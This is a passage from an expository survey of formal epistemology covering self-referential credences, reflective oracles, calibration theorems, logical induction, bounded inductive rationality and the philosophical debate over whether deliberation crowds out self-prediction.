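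Their principle is that if the agent's credence in a sentence lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The agent can thus know its credence to within a millionth, or any smaller margin, but it need not know the exact value. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, works out what happens to sentences like S:

- If the agent's credence in S is above 1/2, the agent is certain that it is, and so is certain that S is false. Its credence should then be 0.
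- If its credence is below 1/2, the agent is certain of that, and so is certain of S. Its credence should then be 1.
- If its credence is exactly 1/2, the agent is certain only that it is extremely close to 1/2. It can be unsure whether it is slightly below, and give that possibility a credence of 1/2.

So the agent's credence in S must be exactly 1/2, which differs from suspending judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Isaac Levi's distinction between having a precise credence that one can't fully make out and having an imprecise attitude. Christiano's agent has the first and Bowen's has the second.

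The agent's ignorance is very strange, though. It is certain, for every positive whole number n, that its credence in S is within 1/n of 1/2, yet it is at least 1/2 confident that its credence is not exactly 1/2. No positive real number is small enough to be the difference. The agent can hold both opinions only because its credences violate countable additivity, the addition rule for infinite lists of mutually exclusive possibilities. Campbell-Moore also notes this defect.

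The principle describes the agent from outside, and the agent's ability to trust it is also limited. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, an Alignment Forum post, gives an impossibility result about agents that believe such a principle of themselves. The agent can be certain that it is coherent, but it can't also give positive credence to the conjunction of its coherence and that inner principle. Similarly, an agent might satisfy the second rule in the proof about λ but couldn't have it as an axiom.

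### Random answers at the threshold

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) instead puts the imprecision in the answers of an oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers whether the probability that a program outputs 1 is greater than p, even if that program consults the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

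Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. Unless q is 1/2, that probability is above or below the threshold, so the oracle isn't allowed to answer at random and must always give the same answer, which we have just ruled out. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes with probability exactly 1/2.

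An agent with such an oracle can reason about a world that contains the agent itself or others like it. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose their acts this way play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) likewise gives every player the same oracle so that they can reason about one another without an infinite regress.

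No ordinary program can replace the oracle, but a program can approximate some reflective oracles. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that some are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge on the oracle's answers, though there is no way to tell from the program how close the estimates are. Kusum also studies a predictor that uses a reflective oracle to forecast a sequence of 0s and 1s, and proves that it is calibrated on every sequence, in a sense that weights some forecasts more heavily than others.

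Her result covers sequences designed to defeat the predictor. Suppose the next digit is 1 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and is 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0.4 or less would always precede a 1, so the predictor can make only finitely many of them without becoming miscalibrated. The same goes for forecasts of 0.6 or more, and for any narrower band around 1/2. The forecasts must therefore approach 1/2. (Logical inductors, the computable reasoners that become nearly certain of their own probabilities, also converge on the threshold for sentences like S, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).)

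### Filling in the jump

S's response function has no fixed point because its graph jumps over the diagonal, from 1 to 0, at a credence of 1/2. These last two proposals have one because they in effect draw a vertical line at 1/2 that joins the two parts of the graph. The line crosses the diagonal where the credence and the chance are both 1/2.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalizes this idea to rules that assign each point a set of permitted values instead of one value. For numbers between 0 and 1, if each set is non-empty and has no gaps, and the graph includes all its limit points, then some number belongs to the set assigned to it. For S, the limit points at 1/2 are 0 and 1, so the set assigned to 1/2 must contain both and, since it can't have gaps, everything between them.

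An agent has credences in infinitely many sentences, so both proofs use a version of the theorem in which each point is a complete assignment of credences or probabilities. Christiano and his colleagues map each assignment of credences to all the coherent assignments on which the agent is certain of the first assignment's values to within any margin, however small. Fallenstein and colleagues let the oracle answer yes with any probability when there is a tie.

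This also explains why Christiano's principle uses margins. If a credence is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, then all credences close enough to it are too. But credences can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 without an exact claim such as "my credence is 1/2" being true of any of them. With exact claims, the graph would be missing some of its limit points, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

Neither proposal changes the outcome when a machine reads someone's credence exactly and that credence is 1/2. The neurologist's machine would not put her brain into the state in question, so a credence of 1/2 would be wrong. The oracle helps only if the machine also has to consult it and so gets a random answer at the threshold. Christiano's agent can keep its credence of 1/2 in S, even though S is false, because it can't rule out that its credence is slightly lower.

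### Do the repairs make the agent accurate?

For S, Christiano's agent does as well as any coherent agent could, though Caie's incoherent pair is more accurate.

The same reasoning that gives S a credence of 1/2 gives λ, "I am not certain of λ", a credence of exactly 1. The agent is then certain of λ, which makes λ false, so it incurs a penalty of 1, the highest possible and much worse than its penalty on S. If its credence were 0.999 instead, λ would be true and the penalty would be one millionth. So a set of credences can be coherent, and as close to transparent as the agent can make it, and still be nearly as far from the truth as possible on a question about itself.

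It is unclear how to score imprecise credences, even before we apply them to S. Suppose someone's credence in rain is the range from 0.2 to 0.8. If we average the Brier penalties of the two endpoints, the range gets a penalty of 0.34 whether or not it rains. A precise credence of 1/2 gets only 0.25 either way, so it dominates the range. If we instead count only the endpoint nearer the truth, the range's penalty is 0.04 either way. The range then dominates a credence of 1/2, which implies that someone who knows a coin is fair should replace their credence of 1/2 in heads with the range.

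No cleverer formula escapes both problems. Any state has one penalty if it rains and another if it doesn't. As a precise credence goes from 0 to 1, its penalty for rain falls continuously from 1 to 0, so for any range whose own penalty for rain is at most 1, some precise credence has the same one. Compare their penalties for a dry day. If the range's penalty is equal or higher, the precise credence is never worse. If the range's penalty is lower, the range dominates the precise credence. (A range with a penalty above 1 for rain is worse than a precise credence of 0.)

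Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. In 2017, Miriam Schoenfield used a result of this kind to argue that anyone who cares only about accuracy must deny that rationality ever requires imprecise credences.

There are several replies. Seidenfeld and his colleagues stopped requiring the score to be a single number, and constructed a strictly proper score with several parts, where later parts only break ties in earlier ones. Their score also relies on a cautious rule for comparing forecasts. A defender of imprecision could accept Schoenfield's argument and conclude that rationality involves more than accuracy, for example respect for how thin one's evidence is. Ben Levinstein has argued that the results don't apply if an imprecise agent is one whose precise credence is indeterminate. There is then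 no extra state to score, because it is indeterminate which ordinary penalty the agent incurs.

The impossibility results compare penalties with the facts held fixed, but S is still no exception if it is false for anyone who lacks a credence below 1/2. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 has the same penalty whether S is true or false. That penalty must be at least 0.25, or the range would dominate a credence of 1/2 in a fair coin. A credence of exactly 1/2 in S has a penalty of 0.25, and switching to it from the range would leave S false. Suspending judgment about S therefore can't be more accurate than being 1/2 confident of it, even by Caie's standard.

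Levinstein's reply leads to a worse result for the two-member committee. If the agent's credence in S is 0, then S is true, and the inaccuracy penalty is 1. If the credence is 1, then S is false, and the penalty is again 1. The penalty is therefore determinate, even though it is indeterminate which credence the agent has. Yet this committee is stable by the test Campbell-Moore proposed in place of Caie's, which evaluates credences by how good they would be given the ones the agent has. Given either member, the other would be best, so the agent has no reason to change the set, although each credence in it has the highest possible penalty.

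## Can a computable agent learn to predict its own beliefs?

A proof that consistent credences about oneself exist doesn't give an agent a method for finding them. No program can compute the credences of Christiano's agent or the answers of a reflective oracle. An agent that is a program has to form opinions about its own beliefs the way it does about anything else, by making forecasts, checking how they turn out and adjusting. The oldest results about such forecasters concern calibration.

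### A forecaster who can't doubt her record

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, knowing all the weather so far. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid 1982) proves that if she is coherent, she is certain that she will be calibrated. On each day when she says 0.3, she thinks rain has a chance of 0.3 given everything she knows, including her own record. By a version of the law of large numbers, she must then give probability 1 to rain falling on 30 percent of those days in the long run. She must also be certain that she will be calibrated on any endless series of days selected using only what she knows the day before, such as Mondays or days after a storm.

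Suppose it has rained on only 20 percent of the days when she said 0.3. Dawid points out that it would be incoherent for her to treat her next 0.3 as 0.2, sensible as that seems, because her 0.3 was already supposed to take the record into account. (Roush's eyewitness could recalibrate because she had learned something new about eyewitnesses.) Dawid thought this a serious problem for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster is as sure of her own calibration as coherence requires.

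Her certainty can also be badly wrong. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who believes that it rains with the same unknown chance every day and starts out thinking all chances are equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, her forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose a machine like the neurologist's makes it rain if and only if her forecast is below 1/2.

| Day | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|
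| 1 | 1/2 | dry |
| 2 | 1/3 | rain |
| 3 | 1/2 | dry |
| 4 | 2/5 | rain |
| 5 | 1/2 | dry |
| 6 | 3/7 | rain |

The pattern continues forever. She says 1/2 on every odd day, and it never rains on any of them.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that every coherent forecaster would be miscalibrated under some possible pattern of weather, so a better model of the weather wouldn't solve the problem. In such a pattern, her forecast x can be computed from the past, and it rains with chance f(x), where f(x) is x + 1/2 for x up to 1/2 and 1 − x above that. This function has no fixed point, so the chance of rain never equals her forecast. On days when she says 0.3, for instance, it rains 80 percent of the time.

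The forecaster does even worse against the neurologist's machine. Her average error is the gap between each forecast and the share of rainy days among the days when she made it, averaged over all days. When her forecast x is below 1/2, it always rains, so the gap is 1 − x, which is more than 1/2. When x is 1/2 or more, it never rains, so the gap is x. Her average error is therefore at least 1/2, whatever method she uses.

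### Randomising and rounding

She can do much better if the machine has to set the weather before it knows her exact forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can bring the observed frequencies as close as she likes to her forecasts, however the machine sets the weather.

For example, suppose the machine can read her plans but can't predict her dice, and makes it rain whenever she is more likely than not to announce a number below 1/2. On odd days she announces 0.49 with probability 0.501, and otherwise 0.51, so it rains. On even days she swaps the two probabilities, so it stays dry. In the long run it rains on 50.1 percent of the days when she says 0.49 and 49.9 percent of the days when she says 0.51, so both forecasts are off by only 0.011.

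But if the machine waits for her announcement, it rains every time she says 0.49 and never when she says 0.51, so her error is always 0.51. Sentences about one's own credences work the same way. Whether "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2" is true depends on the number the agent ends up with, however it picked that number. So randomising, the classic remedy for outcomes that depend on a forecaster's method, doesn't help an agent with beliefs about its own current beliefs.

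In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) relax the test instead. Ordinary calibration checks forecasts of 29.99 and 30.01 percent separately, while smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts before comparing them with the weather. Suppose it rains on 10 of the 200 days when a forecaster says 30.01 percent, and on 80 of the 100 days when she says 29.99 percent. Each forecast is badly off, but it rained on 90 of the 300 days overall, or 30 percent, so she passes the smooth test.

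Against the machine that waits, a forecaster can pass by alternating between 50.01 and 49.99 percent. Dawid's forecaster also passes in the long run, because her forecasts approach 1/2 and it rains every other day. Foster and Hart prove that some forecasting rule guarantees smooth calibration against any opponent, even one that sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The rule is deterministic and uses only a fixed number of past days. If the quantity it forecasts depends continuously on the forecast, most of its forecasts must be close to fixed points, so the rule finds them by trial and error.

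A forecaster can pass either test and still miss an obvious pattern. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One always forecasts a 50 percent chance of rain, while the other forecasts 100 percent on rainy days and 0 percent on dry days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier penalty of 0.25 and the second has a penalty of 0. Anyone who noticed the pattern could make money from the first forecaster by betting on rain on the rainy days.

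### A market in sentences

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI based a theory of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, called logical induction, on this kind of betting. If an agent is a program, the theory covers its uncertainty about its own credences, because its credence in rain on day 1,000 is the output of a computation it may not have run yet.

The probability axioms don't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then arithmetic entails that it is, so a coherent agent must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A real program can only guess the digit until it has computed it.

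*Logical Induction* models the agent's credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true, and its price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the agent's credence in φ that day. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences every day. Traders buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. Each trader is a program whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

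A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that is compatible, by simple logic, with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, if the agent keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy one share a day. It risks 50 cents a day until the theorem prover proves that sentence, then gains 50 cents a day forever. An agent is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

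This is a weaker demand than the classic ban on Dutch books, because a bookie who knows one mathematical fact that the agent doesn't can win money from it for sure. But it still forces the prices to become coherent in the limit. If the prices of φ and not-φ kept adding up to 90 cents, a trader could buy both and gain 10 cents each time without knowing what φ means. The demand is also stronger than smooth calibration, because a trader that bets on rain on even days and against it on odd days would exploit both Dawid's forecaster and the one who alternates between 50.01 and 49.99 percent.

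The amounts that traders buy and sell must also vary continuously with the prices. If traders could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, they would profit at any price. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can see prices only to a finite precision. Christiano's principle avoids contradiction in a similar way by allowing margins, and the reflective oracle does so by answering randomly at the threshold.

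Continuity also makes suitable prices computable. The algorithm gives each trader a budget and a weight, with smaller weights for traders later in the list, and combines more and more of them into a single firm. It then looks for prices at which the firm can't profit. To show that such prices exist, take a continuous rule that raises the price of anything the firm buys and lowers the price of anything it sells, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Such a rule has a fixed point, which is a set of prices it leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to the fixed point that the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the firm never gains more than $1 in total. The firm therefore can't exploit the market, which implies that no single trader can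 either.

### Prices of sentences about prices

A logical inductor can price sentences about its own prices. The introspection theorem concerns a series of sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on that a program can write down quickly, and lower and upper limits aₙ and bₙ, which may depend continuously on the prices. For any quickly computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that on every day n:

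- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is not between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

If today's price is more than δₙ from both limits, the agent is nearly certain, and correct, about whether it lies between them. The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within δₙ of a limit. It also gives no guarantee for any particular day, because the early errors can be arbitrarily large. So a logical inductor approaches transparency over time but may never reach it.

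By a related theorem, the difference between the agent's price for φₙ and its expected value for that price approaches zero as n grows. Self-respect required the same of an agent that is unsure of its own credences.

Suppose a liar-like sentence χₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < p, where p is a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. Then Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p as n grows.

Suppose p is 0.8. If the price keeps returning to 75 cents or less, χₙ is true on those days, so a trader can buy shares for at most 75 cents that turn out to be worth $1. If the price keeps returning to 85 cents or more, a trader can sell shares for at least 85 cents that turn out to be worthless. In a market that no trader exploits, the price must therefore eventually stay between 75 and 85 cents. Which side of 80 cents it falls on must also follow no pattern that an efficient trader could predict. Such a trader must see about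 an 80 percent chance that today's price is just below 80 cents, because otherwise the shares would be underpriced or overpriced.

An agent with enough time could compute the day's price afterwards and find out whether the sentence was true, so its uncertainty is temporary and ordinary, unlike that of Christiano's agent.

### Trusting tomorrow's prices

Logical inductors also come to obey a version of van Fraassen's principle about future credences. If f(n) is some day after n, the difference between the price of φₙ on day n and the price the agent expects, on day n, that φₙ will have on day f(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The agent therefore doesn't keep expecting to be more confident tomorrow than it is today.

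The self-trust theorem is about supposing that one will later be confident. Roughly, it says that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least p.

The exact statement replaces "P_later(φ) > p" with a weight w, which is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises in a straight line to 1 as that price goes from p to p + δ, and then stays at 1. Let Eₙ be the agent's expected value on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if true and 0 if false. The threshold pₙ and the margin δₙ may change from day to day. The theorem says that

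Eₙ(φₙ × w) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(w),

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. If the agent is nearly certain that its later price won't exceed pₙ, both sides are close to zero, and the theorem says almost nothing about what it would believe if the price did. The theorem therefore has force only for suppositions that keep some appreciable probability.

The theorem would be false if it used a sharp threshold instead of a weight. Let φₙ be "my price for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 1/2". If the later price is 1/2 or more, φₙ is false, so on that supposition the agent should be nearly certain that φₙ is false, whereas the sharp version would require it to be at least 1/2 confident that φₙ is true. The weight avoids this because the later price will exceed 1/2 by so little, if at all, that w is close to zero. So a logical inductor can trust its later judgment in general and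 still expect to judge a paradoxical sentence better than its later self will. This kind of self-trust is milder than the axioms of self-respect and of deference to one's future credences, which Cieśliński and colleagues found to cause problems.

### Is an agent that nobody can exploit accurate?

Every day, a logical inductor fails the accuracy standard used to support probabilism. A given digit of pi has only one possible value, so a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 is always less accurate than credence 0 or credence 1, whichever is right. The agent can't avoid this without computing the digit. It seems fairer to compare it with forecasters that also have limited time, and making money by trading against it is closely linked to being more accurate than it.

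Suppose the market prices a sentence at x and a rival forecaster has credence y in it. A trader acts on the rival's opinion by buying y − x shares, or selling if that number is negative. If t is the sentence's truth value, the trader gains (y − x)(t − x), and a little algebra shows that

(y − x)(t − x) = ½[(x − t)² − (y − t)²] + ½(y − x)².

The square bracket is the market's Brier penalty minus the rival's, so the trader gains at least half of the rival's advantage in accuracy. Suppose the theorem prover settles each sentence before the next one comes up, and the rival's credences are quick to compute and continuous in the prices. If the rival's lead grows without limit, and the rival never falls behind by more than a fixed amount, the trader exploits the market. Because a logical inductor can't be exploited in this way, no such rival can gain that kind of lead over it.

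The price of the sentence "today's price is below 1/2" also approaches the best accuracy any price could have. As with S, every precise credence has a penalty of at least 0.25, and a price within 0.01 of 1/2 has a penalty of at most 0.2601.

But this depends on the threshold being 1/2. For "today's price is below 0.8", the agent could hold its price at 0.79 every day. The sentence would always be true, and the penalty would be about 0.044. A logical inductor can't do this, because a trader would buy a share every day for 79 cents and collect $1. Its price has to hover around 0.8, on both sides. *Logical Induction* proves that the share of these sentences that are true returns again and again to about 80 percent. At those times the average penalty is close to

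0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16,

nearly four times the penalty for staying at 0.79.

Resistance to exploitation isn't the same as being as accurate as possible. The trader who beats the agent at 0.79 takes the truth of the sentence as given, and a credence of 1 fits that truth better. Konek and Levinstein's test for states works the same way, so 0.79 is a bad credence to have by that test. By Caie's test, which counts the effects of adopting a credence, 0.79 is better than what a logical inductor does. Logical inductors also can't follow Caie in having credence 0.5 in a liar-like sentence and 1 in its negation, since a trader could sell one share of each for $1.50 and pay out only $1. An agent that nobody can exploit is accuracy-rational by Konek and Levinstein's test, in the long run and compared with efficient rivals, but not by Caie's.

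The continuity rule makes the standard easier only by removing a test that every possible agent would fail. It bars a trader who has credence 1 in χₙ when the price is below the threshold, and 0 otherwise. That trader would never be wrong and would make money every day. But a trader who could read prices exactly would beat any agent, just as the bookie did with bets on S. The agent's safety still depends on its opponents reading prices slightly imprecisely, and someone who computes the exact price before betting can still take its money.

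### How long does it take?

All of these theorems are about the long run. A trader exploits the market only if its gains grow without limit, so nothing that happens on the first million days affects whether an agent is a logical inductor. For example, a logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero on every one of those days.

No program can compute in general how long to wait for a provable sentence's price to settle within a given margin of $1. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and margin, a date after which the price would stay within that margin if the sentence had a proof. We could then run two searches to decide whether a sentence had a proof. One would look for a proof. The other would check every margin for a day after the computed date when the price was too low, which would show that the sentence had no proof. If there is no proof, the second search must succeed,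 because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence never tends to $1. One of the searches would therefore always end, and we could decide provability, which is known to be impossible for a theory that can describe computations.

Calibration theory has a stronger result here. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that the calibration error of randomised forecasters, beyond a chosen tolerance, can shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T days, and prove that no faster rate is possible in general. At this rate, a hundred times as many days makes the excess error ten times smaller. But those forecasters answer one question a day, against an opponent who can't see their random draws, whereas a logical inductor has to price every sentence in its language, including sentences about its own prices.

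Nobody intends the algorithm for practical use. It searches for prices by brute force and cannot be directed towards a question that matters for a decision. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner would need for a given task. *Logical Induction* compares its algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but which has influenced practical methods. The paper suggests trying a small collection of fast traders on a narrow subject to see whether the approach works in finite time.

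### Estimating only what one's own choice will bring

An agent that has to act may not need credences about everything. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of decisions. For each one, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It has no credences about the options it turns down.

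They illustrate the need for such a theory with a choice between two options. Option A pays 1/2. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this decision, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always knows the value of each option and takes the better one cannot exist. If it were going to choose A, B would be worth 1, so it would choose B. If it were going to choose B, B would be worth 0, so it would choose A.

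The theory replaces this knowledge with learning. The agent considers a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for every decision. The agent is boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

- On average, in the limit, its estimates are no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its advice. The rewards on those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

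Now suppose the agent faces the offer repeatedly. One hypothesis is that choosing A earns 1/2, which is correct every time. The agent can't keep estimating less than 1/2, because it would have no bad test results to justify rejecting this hypothesis. Its estimates can't be too high on average either, so it must earn at least 1/2 on average, which it can do only by choosing A nearly always. Another hypothesis is that choosing B earns 1. The agent tests this occasionally by choosing B and gets 0 each time, so its grounds for rejecting the hypothesis get stronger.

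B would have given a reward of 1 on every day the agent chose A, but this never counts as evidence because the theory assigns no reward to options the agent didn't take. The agent also has to test hypotheses, so it must try a neglected option if some hypothesis predicts a higher reward for it. This removes the problem with conditional forecasts, where a forecaster could underrate the better option without ever being corrected.

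Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet the two conditions for any collection of hypotheses that are quick to compute. Such an agent learns to earn at least as much as any option guarantees, so it avoids Dutch books in the limit. It also learns to value a bet on a remote binary digit of pi at 1/2, if no program with its computing power can predict the digits. As with logical induction, these guarantees hold only in the long run. The agent also considers only the reward from its current decision.

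The theory requires less of the agent's beliefs than logical induction does. The first condition rules out estimates that are too high on average but allows ones that are too low, so an agent can meet both conditions while regularly earning more than it expects.

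## Can an agent predict its own choices while making them?

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's agent estimates the reward only for the option it takes. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn made a stronger claim, which Levi summed up by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. They held that someone who is deliberating has no credence about which option she will choose, not even for the one she ends up choosing.

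In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates two versions of the thesis. On the weak version, a deliberating agent doesn't give any of her options a credence of 0 or 1. On the strong version, she doesn't give them credences at all. Both versions concern only the choice she is making now, so she can still predict what she will do next year, what other people will do, and what would happen if she took a given option.

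### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi both start from Ramsey's idea that people's credences are revealed by the bets they are willing to make. Someone with credence 2/3 in rain will pay up to £10 for a bet that returns £15 if it rains, or up to £4 for one that returns £6.

Bets on one's own acts don't reveal credences as other bets do. Suppose a woman would rather stay in than go out, but a gain of more than £4 would change her mind. If a bet on her going out costs £10 and returns £15, she stands to gain £5, so she should take the bet and go out. If it costs £4 and returns £6, she stands to gain only £2, so she should refuse it and stay in. The ratio of price to payout is 2/3 in both cases, so no single credence explains what she does. Spohn concluded that she has no betting rate for going out, and therefore no credence in it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation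 and Prediction*, explain that a bet on one's own act just adds a reward to one of the options. Her response therefore reflects her preferences rather than her expectations about what she will do.

Levi instead argues from betting rates. Suppose an agent prefers option A to option B, and someone offers her a bet that pays £1 if she chooses A. At any price up to £1, she can take the bet, choose A and be no worse off than if she had chosen A without it. Her fair price is therefore £1, and if credences are betting rates, she is certain that she will choose A. But Levi also holds, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), that an agent's options include only what she regards as seriously possible. B would then not be an option, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by giving up the agent's credences about what she will choose. He doesn't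 think that having them is incoherent, only that she can't use them to calculate the expected values of her options.

Rabinowicz replies that Levi has shown only that the agent would accept the bet and the act together. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he might not change lanes. Likewise, the agent shouldn't pay £1 for the bet if she has any doubt that she will choose A. Levi answers that she can have no such doubt, because she controls both the bet and the act. That may be true once the bet is offered, but then the price she would pay reflects what she can bring about, not how likely she thought A was before the offer.

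Rabinowicz grants that the agent has no betting rate for her current options, since an offer to bet changes what she is likely to do. He concludes that credences aren't always betting rates. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, make the same objection to the betting interpretation in general.

Rabinowicz also describes a betting arrangement that wouldn't interfere with the agent's choice. The agent commits herself to trading a £1 bet on A at a certain price, with no idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. If her credence in A is 0.3, she expects to lose 10p if she has to buy at 40p or sell at 20p. Only a price of 30p carries no expected loss on either side, so if she judges the commitment by its worse side, the price she accepts reveals her credence. The commitment also gives her no new reason to choose A or avoid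 it. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely uncertain about which side they will have to take.

Spohn also argued, more simply, that these credences have no use, because the agent will choose the act she likes best however probable it is. Rabinowicz replies that useless credences would be harmless, and that these ones are useful. If she thinks she is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option, she needn't spend much time on it. These credences also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man believes that Death will be waiting in whichever of two cities, Damascus or Aleppo, he is likely to visit. As he leans towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, which makes him lean towards the other.

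Joyce thinks agents must be able to have beliefs about their own acts while deliberating, although these beliefs don't help justify the acts. According to Liu and Price, he also holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do. They argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, because Joyce treats what Ramsey would have called an intention as a kind of belief.

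### Does the credence vanish?

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek objects that the thesis makes credences disappear for no good reason. Suppose that in the afternoon you are 50 percent confident that you will choose red wine with dinner. According to the thesis, your credence vanishes when you begin to deliberate at seven, and you have one again once you have decided. Neither change happens by conditionalisation, and you needn't have learned anything at seven except that it was time to choose.

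The gap also spreads. In another of Hájek's examples, someone is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he had a credence that she will be worried, he would have to have the same credence that he will go to Iraq. A looser connection has a similar effect. Suppose he thinks the chance of worry is 0.9 if he goes to Iraq and 0.1 if he goes to Italy. A credence of 0.3 that she will be worried then commits him to a credence of

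(0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

that he will go to Iraq. So while he deliberates, he can't have a credence in anything whose probability depends on his choice.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend the thesis by arguing that such gaps are common. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75 percent confident that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that her credence is still 75 percent, and she doesn't have a new one yet. Liu and Price think of deliberation as a kind of updating, during which old predictions lose their authority. They accept that we could, if we liked, use the word "credence" for both Marple's old 75 percent and a phone assistant's estimate of what its owner will do.

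On one account, deliberation is special because of how people answer questions about their own minds. People can learn what they believe by attending to the world, and similarly, someone who wants to know what she will do considers what to do.

The comparison with Marple is weaker than it looks, because she has new evidence and a person who starts deliberating may have none. The point about how people answer such questions is stronger, but it supports Joyce's claim better than Levi's. A woman who can decide whether to go out may set aside a forecast that she will stay in, but that doesn't mean she has no forecast. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) goes further, arguing that the usual objections don't justify a complete ban on using self-predictions in deliberation.

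### What a gap would mean for accuracy

If the strong thesis were true, a deliberating agent would have no credences about its current choice or anything that depends on it, and so no Brier penalty for them, but this wouldn't make the agent more accurate. If a missing credence counted as perfect, the most accurate agent would be one with no opinions. If each missing credence had a fixed penalty, the problems with scoring imprecise credences would return. The natural response is to score only the propositions the agent has credences in, such as those about the past. The dominance theorem would still apply to those propositions.

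The agent could also keep conditional credences, such as a credence that his wife will be worried if he goes to Iraq. But we could check these only for the option he takes, as with conditional forecasts.

The thesis also wouldn't eliminate beliefs that affect their own truth. The sentence S isn't an option anyone is choosing. In Greaves's case Leap, Bob would have no credence that he will jump, but he could still have a credence that he will clear the chasm if he jumps, and that credence would affect his chance of clearing it.

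Accuracy doesn't support the gap either. Levi's argument first implies that an agent is certain it will choose the option it prefers. If the agent then chooses that option, its certainty has a penalty of zero. Levi rejects the certainty because it would leave the agent nothing to choose between, not because it would be inaccurate.

### A self-model in place of planning

Decision theory doesn't require choices to be unpredictable. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, points out that researchers in artificial intelligence use it while assuming that an agent's acts are predictable from its design and inputs. Some theorists have therefore built such predictions into the agent.

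The standard model of an ideal learning agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers a vast class of computer-generated environments, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates the weights with each observation. It chooses an action by working out the best plan for everything that could follow. Two possible actions and two possible observations at each step produce more than a million possible histories after ten steps.

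Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, in 2023. Besides its model of the environment, the agent has a self-model, a weighted mixture of policies it might be following. A policy gives the probability of each action after each possible history. After each action, the agent gives more weight to the policies under which that action was likely.

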